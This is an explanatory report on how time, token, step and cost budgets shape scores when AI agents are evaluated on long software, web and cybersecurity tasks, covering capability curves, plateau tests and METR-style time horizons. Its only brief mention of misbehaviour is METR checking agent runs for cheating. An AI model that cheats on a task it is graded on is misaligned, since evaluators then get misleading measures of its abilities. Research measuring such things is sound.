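# Evaluation windows and iteration budgets for testing AI agents on long tasks

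## What do evaluation windows and iteration budgets limit?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly acts through tools, sees the results and decides what to do next. Companies, governments and academic groups test agents on tasks that would take a skilled person hours or weeks, such as rewriting a large program in another programming language or breaking into a simulated company network. They use the scores to compare models, track the speed of progress and judge whether a model has become dangerous.

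The evaluation window is the stretch of time or work during which an agent may act and have its results counted. A budget is any cap on that window, such as ten hours, a single answer, or five million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). An iteration budget caps the number of times the agent may go round the loop or try again. A failure inside the window can mean that the task was beyond the agent, or only that the agent had not finished. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare a tight budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.

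### One task, from the first command to the grade

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 20 software tasks, one of which is to write a decompressor for the Zstandard file format in C. For each task, the agent gets written instructions and a container, which is a sealed-off computing environment with its own files. For most tasks, it also gets some checks that it can run as often as it likes. The evaluator withholds a stricter set of tests and a human-written solution, which proves that the task is possible. The time limit is between two and ten hours, depending on the task.

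A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or scaffold), lets it carry out tasks. The harness sends the model the instructions and a list of tools. The model might reply with a command to list the files. The harness runs the command in the container, adds the command and its output to the conversation record, and sends the record back to the model. This is one step, or turn. In the next few steps, the model might read the format's specification, write some code, compile it, get an error message and correct the mistake. After perhaps several hundred steps, the visible checks pass, the model reports that it has finished, and the harness ends the run. The hidden tests then make 43 comparisons on the decompressor and return a pass or a fail. The grade depends only on the files left in the container, not on how the model produced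 them.

A run lasts from the fresh start to that end. A submission is an answer handed in for grading, and each SWE-Marathon run produces just one. Other tests let the agent submit, read the reply and carry on. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run, but ended a run early if a separate model judged three or more answers in a row to be the same in substance.

The harness controls what the model sees, which tools it has and when it must stop, so a score measures the model and harness together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

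### The kinds of limit

Inspect, the UK institute's open-source harness, has separate limits for clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens and money. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, when a run hits one of them, Inspect still scores whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as incorrect. The run therefore counts in the average the same way as one that failed within the limits. Statisticians would call it censored, because it shows only that success, if possible at all, would have needed more than the limit. Such runs can be common. Of 526 failed SWE-Marathon runs in which Desai and colleagues traced the failure to the agent, 165 had run out of time.

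**Wall-clock time** is easy to enforce and understand, but the amount of work that fits into an hour depends on how fast the model's servers respond, how long the compiler takes and how many other requests are waiting. Inspect's working-time limit excludes time spent waiting for a busy server but includes the time tools take. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on programming and optimisation problems. They abandoned wall-clock time as a measure because it is affected by these delays and because agents working in parallel can use more tokens in an hour than one agent can. When they increased the number of worker agents from one to fifteen, elapsed time fell by a factor of about seven.

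**Steps or turns** count calls to the model, so a slow server doesn't use up the budget. However, a step can be anything from a one-line file listing to a long piece of reasoning followed by a script that runs for an hour. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can increase a task from twenty operations to eighty, so a step cap is partly a cap on mistakes. A message cap differs from a step cap because one turn that calls several tools produces several messages.

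**Total tokens**, which count everything the model reads and writes, are the closest measure of the computation the model itself performs. They are a fair measure only when the model and its settings stay the same, and they exclude work done outside the model. For example, a program that trains a neural network overnight on a graphics processor (GPU) may use almost no tokens.

An **experiment compute** budget specifies the hardware an agent can use. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each agent one A100 GPU and eight processor cores for ten hours, plus five million tokens, and the agent can check its remaining time and tokens at any point. Whichever runs out first limits what the agent can do. If each experiment takes five hours, the agent can run only two in sequence, however many tokens it has left. An agent that reasons at length before every command could use up its tokens while the GPU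 sits idle. Calls that the agent's own programs make to the model also count toward the token limit, so the agent can't avoid the limit by moving its reasoning into a script.

**Money** is the natural common unit for a company paying the bill, but as a measure of effort it depends on price lists. At the prices Desai and colleagues report, a dollar buys more than eleven times as many input tokens from DeepSeek V4 Pro as from Claude Opus 4.8. Tools can also charge fees, which made up a material part of the cost in several runs in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026). That paper plots the success of security agents separately against dollars, tokens and tool calls.

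The limit on **submissions within a run** caps how many times the agent may be wrong. Extra submissions are more useful under oracle feedback, where the grader tells the agent whether each answer is correct. Without that feedback, the agent has only its own doubts about an answer as a reason to submit another.

**Independent runs** are fresh starts, and nothing carries over from one to the next, neither a half-built program nor a mistaken belief about the task. Evaluators report several runs in two very different ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k the probability that all of them do. If a single run of some task succeeds with probability p, then

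pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

If each run succeeds independently with probability p = 0.3, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 83%, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.2%. An evaluator with a fixed total budget can choose between one long run (serial allocation) and several shorter ones (parallel allocation).

Converting one kind of limit into another requires measurement. McFadyen and colleagues had to do this because published results seldom give the limits in full. Of the 61 sources they checked, 42 gave no token budget and 47 gave no time limit. For two benchmarks, they let agents run far past the usual caps and recorded how many tokens each run had used when it reached the cap. They averaged these counts for each model, then took the median of these averages across models.

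| Benchmark | Customary cap | Equivalent in total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real code repositories) | 50 turns | 473,000 |
| | 250 turns | 16 million |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 minutes | about 1 million |
| | 3.3 hours | 7.3 million |

These rates come from six models in one harness and can't be assumed to hold in another. Token use also didn't grow in proportion to the limits. It rose about sevenfold when runs were allowed 20 times as many minutes, which makes sense if many runs ended well before the longer cap, but 34-fold when they were allowed five times as many turns.

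### Why token counts outrun the work

Most of that growth comes from repetition. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the accumulated history at every step. Suppose that each step adds 2,000 tokens of commands, results and reasoning. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the hundredth. The sum is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million input tokens,

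for a run that produced 200,000 tokens of new material. At 200 steps the new material has doubled and the total has roughly quadrupled, to 40.2 million. With steps of constant size, going from 50 turns to 250 would multiply the tokens by about 25. The measured factor of 34 suggests that later steps were also somewhat larger.

Two techniques reduce the effects of this growth. Caching lowers the price of repeated tokens, but not their number. The provider stores the conversation so far in processed form, and the next request reads that copy and processes only what is new. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. The input of the 100-step run would cost about $40 without caching. With caching, it would cost about $3, made up of $1 to write the 200,000 new tokens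 and about $2 to read the 9.9 million repeated ones. By default, the stored copy expires after five minutes without use. If an agent waits ten minutes for a test suite, the evaluator may therefore have to pay for the whole history to be processed again, unless they have bought the one-hour version.

Some evaluators build these prices into the token budget. *Agent in a Bottle* counts an output token as two tokens and a cached input token as a tenth of one, so the example's 10.1 million input tokens would count as about 1.2 million. Inspect can apply a similar formula or count only output tokens. A budget of "five million tokens" can therefore allow several times as many actual tokens under one counting method as under another.

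Context compaction reduces the repetition itself by replacing older history with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives two reasons for doing this. A long conversation has to fit inside the context window (the most text a model can take in at once), and answer quality declines as a conversation grows. If the harness in the example compacted the history to 10,000 tokens after step 50, the 100 steps would use about 5.7 million input tokens, including those read to produce the summary. Without compaction, the same run would fill a 200,000-token window at step 100 and have to stop there, even if its budget allowed more steps.

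UK AISI's *Compaction* describes several ways to shorten an agent's input. By default, Inspect does this when the input reaches 90% of the context window. A model may summarize the task, the state of the work, the discoveries so far and the next steps, or the harness may delete old tool results or drop the oldest messages. Each method loses information. If a summary omits a detail, the model can no longer see it unless the agent saved it to a file. Two evaluators who use the same token cap but different compaction rules are therefore testing somewhat different agents.

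The SWE-Marathon figures give an idea of the scale. Across 1,300 runs, Desai and colleagues found a median of 7.6 million tokens, a mean of 27.2 million and a maximum of 877.4 million. Input came to 36.3 billion tokens and output to 192.7 million, so the text that the models actually wrote was about half a percent of the total. The harness mattered enormously. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens in Terminus 2, a plain open-source harness, and 4.8 million in Codex, OpenAI's own product. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 4.4 million in Terminus 2 to 21.9 million in Claude Code. A cap of one million tokens would leave the typical GPT-5.5 run in Terminus 2 alone and stop the typical Codex run about a fifth of the way through its tokens. (Heavier use did not go with more success in these runs.)

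Token use can vary widely even when the same agent repeats the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. Runs of the same task differed by up to a factor of 30 in tokens, although the longest of the four runs, measured in tokens, was typically about twice the length of the shortest. A cap set near the average will cut off some attempts at a task but not others.

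### Which submission counts

When a run contains several submissions, the evaluator has to choose one to score. McFadyen and colleagues mainly score the best one, so a run on a pass-or-fail task succeeds if any of its answers was correct. This lets them draw a capability curve, which plots performance against budget, from a single set of long runs. A run that has used κ tokens when it first submits a correct answer counts as 0 at every budget below κ and as 1 from there on. The height of the curve at budget t is the share of runs with κ no greater than t. The curve can never fall as the budget grows, since a run that finds the right answer at two million tokens still counts as a success after replacing it with a wrong one at three million.

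The first submission shows what the agent offers before it can reconsider, and the last shows what a user would find when the job is finished. Under oracle feedback, the best and last submissions are the same on pass-or-fail tasks because the run ends at the first correct answer. Without feedback, they can differ. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored their no-feedback runs by the first or last submission instead of the best, success fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. It did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept correct answers once they had them. Scoring the best submission assumes that someone can identify the good answer afterwards. In a small pilot, a language model did much of this selection on some benchmarks, so the assumption is less generous than it sounds, at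 least for those.

### Did, could and would

If a decompressor fails three of its 43 hidden comparisons when the time limit expires, the agent scores zero. That score correctly records what the agent did in this harness within that limit.

A score of zero is very little evidence of what the agent could have done with a larger budget. It might have needed only another twenty minutes, or it might have been repeating the same steps without progress since the second hour. Only longer runs can distinguish these cases. If scores level off as the runs get longer, the plateau shows the limit of one arrangement of tools, feedback and memory, and a different harness might exceed it.

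The agent's performance in deployment is a third quantity, and it can be higher or lower than the test score. A user may stop the job after ten minutes because of the bill, while a well-funded attacker may run a hundred copies in parallel for a week. McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, such as by running the code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. A doctor who asks for advice gets one ungraded reply, so the best score from many submissions overstates the agent's performance for that use. An attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked, so the score from a single submission under a tight cap probably understates what the agent could do for them.

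## How much does a larger budget raise the score?

The gain ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, depending on the task, the model and the starting budget. A capability curve shows these differences because it gives the score at every budget up to the largest one tested.

### Drawing the curve

On a pass-or-fail task, the curve at a given budget is the share of runs that have succeeded by then. McFadyen and colleagues extend this to tasks with partial credit. If run i first earns its best score, s_i, after κ_i tokens, then at a budget of t tokens it contributes

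S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve is the average of these contributions over all N runs:

S(t) = (S_1(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N.

Suppose an agent tries a pass-or-fail task five times. It succeeds after 0.4 million, 1.5 million and 6 million tokens, and fails twice. Plotted against the token budget, its success rate is zero until 0.4 million tokens, where it rises to 20%, then to 40% at 1.5 million and 60% at 6 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at one million tokens would report 20%.

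On tasks with partial credit, this definition means the curve can understate what the agent achieved early on. A run that scores 0.5 after 10,000 tokens and 0.6 after two million counts as zero until two million. Reading low-budget scores from long runs also assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a low cap, but an agent that knew its budget was nearly gone might have submitted something sooner.

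### Gains on five benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple harness, which compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. Each model tried each of 398 tasks five times with feedback on its submissions and five times without, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. The tasks came from TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench, FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check) and Humanity's Last Exam (short-answer expert questions from many academic fields). Token caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million.

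The study also reuses two earlier sets of cybersecurity results. In the first, ten models tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where the agent has to exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text, with a cap of 50 million tokens. In the second, five models tried The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with a cap of up to 100 million.

For the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their own cap with the score at the typical budget in published evaluations. Where published budgets covered a range, they used the highest. The increase in budget varied widely between benchmarks, so the last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

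| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
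| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose by 1.3 points with a budget increase of only 37%. Relative to the size of the budget increase, that gain is nearly as large as the one on FrontierMath. By contrast, HealthBench scores rose by a third of a point with a budget more than 600 times as large.

These averages are rough. McFadyen and colleagues don't define the ± figures, which probably describe the spread across the six models. If so, some models gained far more than 12 points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and others gained very little. The FrontierMath result also comes from only twelve problems, so a model that goes from never solving one of them to always solving it gains 8.3 points. Those problems are public, and the newer models may have seen them in training.

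The gain reported for Humanity's Last Exam is probably somewhat too high. The comparison treats the typical budget of 64,000 tokens as a limit on all tokens, but it was originally a limit on output alone, so the true starting point was probably higher.

### Where the comparison starts

According to *More compute, more capability*, a companion article from the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points were smaller because they started from larger budgets. At 1 million tokens, many runs that will succeed have not yet reached a solution, but by 7.3 million or 16 million, most of them have.

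The units probably differ as well. AISI doesn't say whether its 25% is a gain in percentage points or a relative increase, but the same article gives a gain of about 22% for Humanity's Last Exam, up to a budget of 5 million tokens. If that figure describes the same runs, it can't be in points, because the average score rose by only 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, and the curve never falls, so no part of that range can show a larger gain. A relative increase is plausible for the 25% too. The six models averaged about 66% on the two software benchmarks at the full caps, so a relative gain of 25% would mean they rose 13 points, from about 53%.

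For TerminalBench, AISI's starting point is arguably closer to ordinary practice. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, and one million to its shortest, ten minutes. The median task allows only 15 minutes, so a standard TerminalBench evaluation probably misses more than the 1.3 points. How much a SWE-Bench Pro evaluation misses depends on whether the evaluator allows 50 turns or 250.

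### Testing for a plateau

To judge whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget. If y(cap) is the score at the cap and y(cap/2) the score at half the cap, then

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2).

Dividing the gain from one doubling of the token budget by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, gives g, the gain in points per tenfold increase. If a model scores 64% at 5 million tokens and 65% at 10 million, then g = 1 / 0.301 = 3.3. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when g is below 1, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

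By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The two oldest models levelled off early on FrontierMath, while most of their successors kept improving. On The Last Ones, the oldest model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the newest (Claude Mythos Preview) both levelled off, probably because the first had got stuck and the second had completed most of the attack.

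SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, perhaps because just a few runs can change how a curve is classified. Under one feedback condition, each model made 500 runs, so each success adds 0.2 percentage points to the score. Two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to change a curve from "flat" to "rising". On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one success is enough. A single model's classification on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence. Agreement among all ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks is much stronger evidence.

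A curve can also flatten because the harness ends runs before they use up their budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 8% of the runs without feedback used all 30 million tokens. The harness stopped the others because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, so a higher cap would have made no difference to them. On TerminalBench, 34% used up the budget.

The cybersecurity results are the clearest example of scores rising steadily with budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points, and each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the last. The average run under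 the 50-million-token cap still cost only about $10. Newer models continued to gain at large budgets, where older ones gained less.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, because it solves the same tasks more often, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure each of these separately:

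- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Requiring two successes excludes tasks that it solved once by luck.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within the model's reach.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens that the model needs to solve those tasks.

They then estimated how each quantity changed with a model's release date, accounting for task difficulty. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

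| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, so McFadyen and colleagues conclude that these two account for most of the progress between generations. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, reach improved more on harder tasks.

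Efficiency improved less consistently, but the gains could be large. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a capture-the-flag task. These figures cover different sets of tasks, because newer models also solve harder ones, which may take more tokens. On the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model could solve, the reduction was about 60%.

Better efficiency moves the curve to the left, letting a model reach the same score on a smaller budget. Better reach raises the right-hand end of the curve, where budgets are large, so an evaluator who stops at a small budget may never see the improvement. The averages also hide tasks on which newer models did worse than their predecessors, which AISI reports were roughly 10–30% of the total, depending on the benchmark.

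### Twice as many steps on the web

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 200 tasks on live websites, such as planning a trip or comparing products from several shops. The agent sees screenshots of a browser, and clicks and types as a person would. Each task has about six requirements, and the agent succeeds only if it meets them all. A language model checks each requirement separately, and its grades agreed with human graders about 93% of the time on a sample of 120 runs.

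With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks. With 200 steps, it completed 76.5%. These percentages correspond to 89 and 153 tasks. (The paper prints 86 for the first count, which would be 43%.)

In the 100-step runs, progress seemed to slow after about 80 steps, which could easily have passed for the start of a plateau. In the longer runs, however, the score continued to climb:

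| Steps allowed | Tasks completed by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44.5% |
| 120 | 50.5% |
| 150 | 59.5% |
| 180 | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |

The last 20 steps added 9.5 points, more than the first 20 steps after the old limit. If the plateau test used steps instead of tokens, g would be 106. No score can rise by 106 points, but a curve with that slope is far from flat.

Opus gained as much as it did partly because, under the shorter limit, it often kept collecting information until its steps ran out and never produced the document or spreadsheet the user had asked for. More steps gave it time to finish, though 14.5% of its runs still reached the limit at 200 steps. Jang and colleagues calculate that the score would have been at most 86% even if all of those runs had eventually succeeded, so at least 14% of the tasks failed for reasons other than the step limit.

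A much smaller open model, Qwen-3.5-9B, gained nothing from the same extension. On 76 hard tasks that both models tried with 200 steps, Opus had solved about 10% by step 100 and 64.5% by step 200. Qwen had solved one task by step 100 and solved no more after that. It often switched back and forth between browser tabs without meeting any of the task's requirements.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Some tasks need far larger budgets than any of these. *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its own version against visible tests. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the tests stay hidden until the end, and a solution counts only if it passes every test.

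Most attempts in the original study had a budget of one billion tokens, and the current leaderboard allows ten billion tokens and seven days. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure. Many software benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, and a $10 limit would have stopped the gotree run at 4% of its actual cost.

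One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Even with such large budgets, agents were still making progress on the harder programs when they hit their token limits, according to a summary of the first experiments shared in *Links for 2026-04-12* (axisofordinary, 2026).

MirrorCode shows that an agent can make good use of hundreds of dollars' worth of computation on a single task. It gives less evidence of how much a larger budget raises the score, because Epoch AI gives no curve of score against budget for these runs. The target programs are also open source, so the models had probably seen many of them in training. Agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had apparently memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results, but it can't rule out that memorisation helped.

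### When more tokens made no difference

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) reports tests by a network of government AI institutes. In the cybersecurity part, two unnamed open-source models had ten tries at each of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier tasks from Intercode. The limit was 2.5 million tokens in the main runs and 5 million in a second set.

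The testers then used these runs to simulate smaller limits, from 10,000 tokens upwards, using the same calculation as for a capability curve. Both models reached diminishing returns before one million tokens. On Intercode, model F solved more than half of the tasks with 125,000 tokens.

The model labelled E hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate, which stayed at about 10%. Seah and colleagues conclude that Model E was using its tokens unproductively and that the limit was not the reason for its failures.

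Opus 4.6 reached its 100-step limit in only 39% of *Odysseys* runs, but doubling that limit raised its score by 32 points. The share of runs that reach a limit is therefore a poor predictor of how much a higher limit would raise the score.

The Cybench result comes from 400 runs with a success rate near 10%, so chance could easily hide a gain of one or two points, which McFadyen and colleagues' test would count as continued growth. Five million tokens is also small compared with the budgets in AISI's cyber tests, where some solutions appeared only after 10 million. One doubling did little for Model E, but a budget of 50 million might still have helped.

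### Why some curves keep rising

The best evidence suggests that the gain from a larger budget depends on the model. In *Odysseys*, Opus and Qwen had 200 steps each on the same hard tasks, and only Opus made use of the second hundred. AISI found a similar difference between older and newer models with the same type of harness. It explains that until late 2025, many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly just added cost. The two models in the joint exercise may have had the same problem, but this is hard to check because they are anonymous.

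Longer tasks also tend to need larger budgets. AISI compared the time that skilled people need for 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. Tasks that took people ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, with a lot of variation. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Scores on a benchmark of short tasks will therefore plateau at a budget that would cut off a long task near the beginning.

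AISI also suggests that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. This fits the results on TerminalBench and the cyber tasks. It also fits those on HealthBench, where the agent has no tools and can't tell whether its medical advice was good. It fits Humanity's Last Exam less well, because scores there rose by 8.3 points even though the agents had no tools or feedback.

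Telling the agents their scores raised the gain on HealthBench only from 0.1 points to 0.5, so the lack of a check does not seem to be the whole problem there. On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback nearly doubled the gain, to 15.5 points. McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible reasons for HealthBench's flat curve: the models may lack the medical knowledge, the harness may not suit the task, or the language model that grades the answers may fail to recognise better ones.

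## How do budget limits distort time horizons and trends?

A time horizon expresses an agent's results on many tasks as a length of human working time. METR introduced the measure in 2025, and its chart of horizons against model release dates is now a standard reference in arguments about how fast AI is progressing. A token cap lowers the horizon of any model that runs out of tokens on long tasks. Stronger models tend to lose more, so keeping the same cap for years can also make progress look slower than it is.

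### From human hours to a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Their original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, which takes eight hours, is to rewrite part of a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster on a graphics processor.

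According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR starts by timing contractors who have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks.

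A task counts as long only if people couldn't easily divide it up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault, can be a single long task.

The agent then makes six independent runs at each task, up to a token limit and a time limit. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the task's human time, t:

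p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape, when plotted against the logarithm of t. The parameter h is the human time at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate q:

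H(q) = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β).

The 50% horizon is therefore h, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For an agent with h = 2 hours and β = 0.86, the 80% horizon is 24 minutes, and the agent would succeed on 20% of ten-hour tasks. The fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is about what Kwa and colleagues found for the models of early 2025.

METR plots leading models' time horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

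Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

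### Why a cap removes the long tasks first

The fit treats running out of tokens the same as giving a wrong answer. In practice, the token cap affects long tasks more than short ones, so it mostly lowers the long-task end of the curve rather than the whole curve.

For each tenfold rise in human time, AISI found a five- to tenfold rise in the tokens needed. The relationship was roughly a power law, both for 211 of METR's software tasks and for 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks:

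tokens needed = c × t^b,

with an exponent b of about 0.7 to 1.0.

Suppose that a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens, so that c = 2 million when t is in hours. The longest task that fits under a cap is then

t = (cap / 2 million)^(1/b).

For b = 0.9, a cap of 2.5 million tokens gives 1.25^(1/0.9), or about 1.3 hours. A cap of 50 million gives 25^(1/0.9), or about 36 hours. The exponent hardly matters at the lower cap but matters a great deal at the higher one:

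| Exponent b | Longest task within 2.5 million tokens | Longest task within 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 hours | 99 hours |
| 0.9 | 1.3 hours | 36 hours |
| 1.0 | 1.25 hours | 25 hours |

The real cut-off is less sharp. The power law describes whichever agent's successful run used the fewest tokens, so a typical run would need more tokens and would hit the cap on shorter tasks. The data also include only tasks that some agent solved. If the long tasks that need the most tokens are missing because every agent ran out of tokens on them, the true exponent is higher than the fitted one.

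AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Taken literally, these figures imply an exponent of about 1.7 between a minute and an hour, where tokens increase a thousandfold. That is well outside AISI's range. The fitted exponent is the better guide, and the round figures are probably just orders of magnitude.

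A cap can distort the trend even if it treats every model alike. For example, three models released eight months apart might have 50% horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours with unlimited tokens, so that the horizon doubles every four months. If the cap prevented any run from finishing a task longer than 1.3 hours, an evaluator would see a modest improvement from the first model to the second and almost none from the second to the third. Under real caps, models can still finish some longer tasks, especially when newer models need fewer tokens, so the measured trend would usually slow rather than flatten.

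### Cyber horizons at two budgets

AISI measured this effect on its capture-the-flag tasks by estimating an 80% horizon for each token cap, counting only the successes that came within that cap. When the cap rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

That sevenfold rise is only a quarter of what the larger token budget alone would allow. With an exponent of 0.9, a budget 20 times as large could fit tasks 28 times as long. But an 80% horizon also requires the agent to succeed four times out of five, and extra tokens can't fix every cause of failure.

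For models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. For example, if the horizon doubled every eight months at 2.5 million tokens, it would double every five months at 50 million. AISI attributes this difference to newer models making better use of long runs, which means the low cap understates their abilities more than those of older models.

AISI had earlier estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, using a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Estimating the doubling time at 50 million tokens requires a fit to the same models over the same dates. Dividing 4.7 by 1.6 to get 2.9 months is not a valid substitute, because the 4.7-month estimate covers models since late 2024, whereas the 60% figure comes from the later, shorter period. Progress in that period could have been faster or slower than the earlier average even under the old cap.

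The 60% figure also comes from comparing two lines fitted to a small number of frontier models, so it is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The direction is easier to trust because both lines use the same tasks and models.

### From Time Horizon 1.1 to the November 2026 update

METR's own series changed in January 2026 for a different reason. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also moved the evaluations from METR's own software to Inspect. The change of software made little difference overall, but the new mix of tasks altered the recent trend:

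| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the whole period stayed the same partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models. The revisions for later models were substantial. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Lower estimates for the older of these models and higher ones for the newer made the trend line steeper, although the models hadn't changed.

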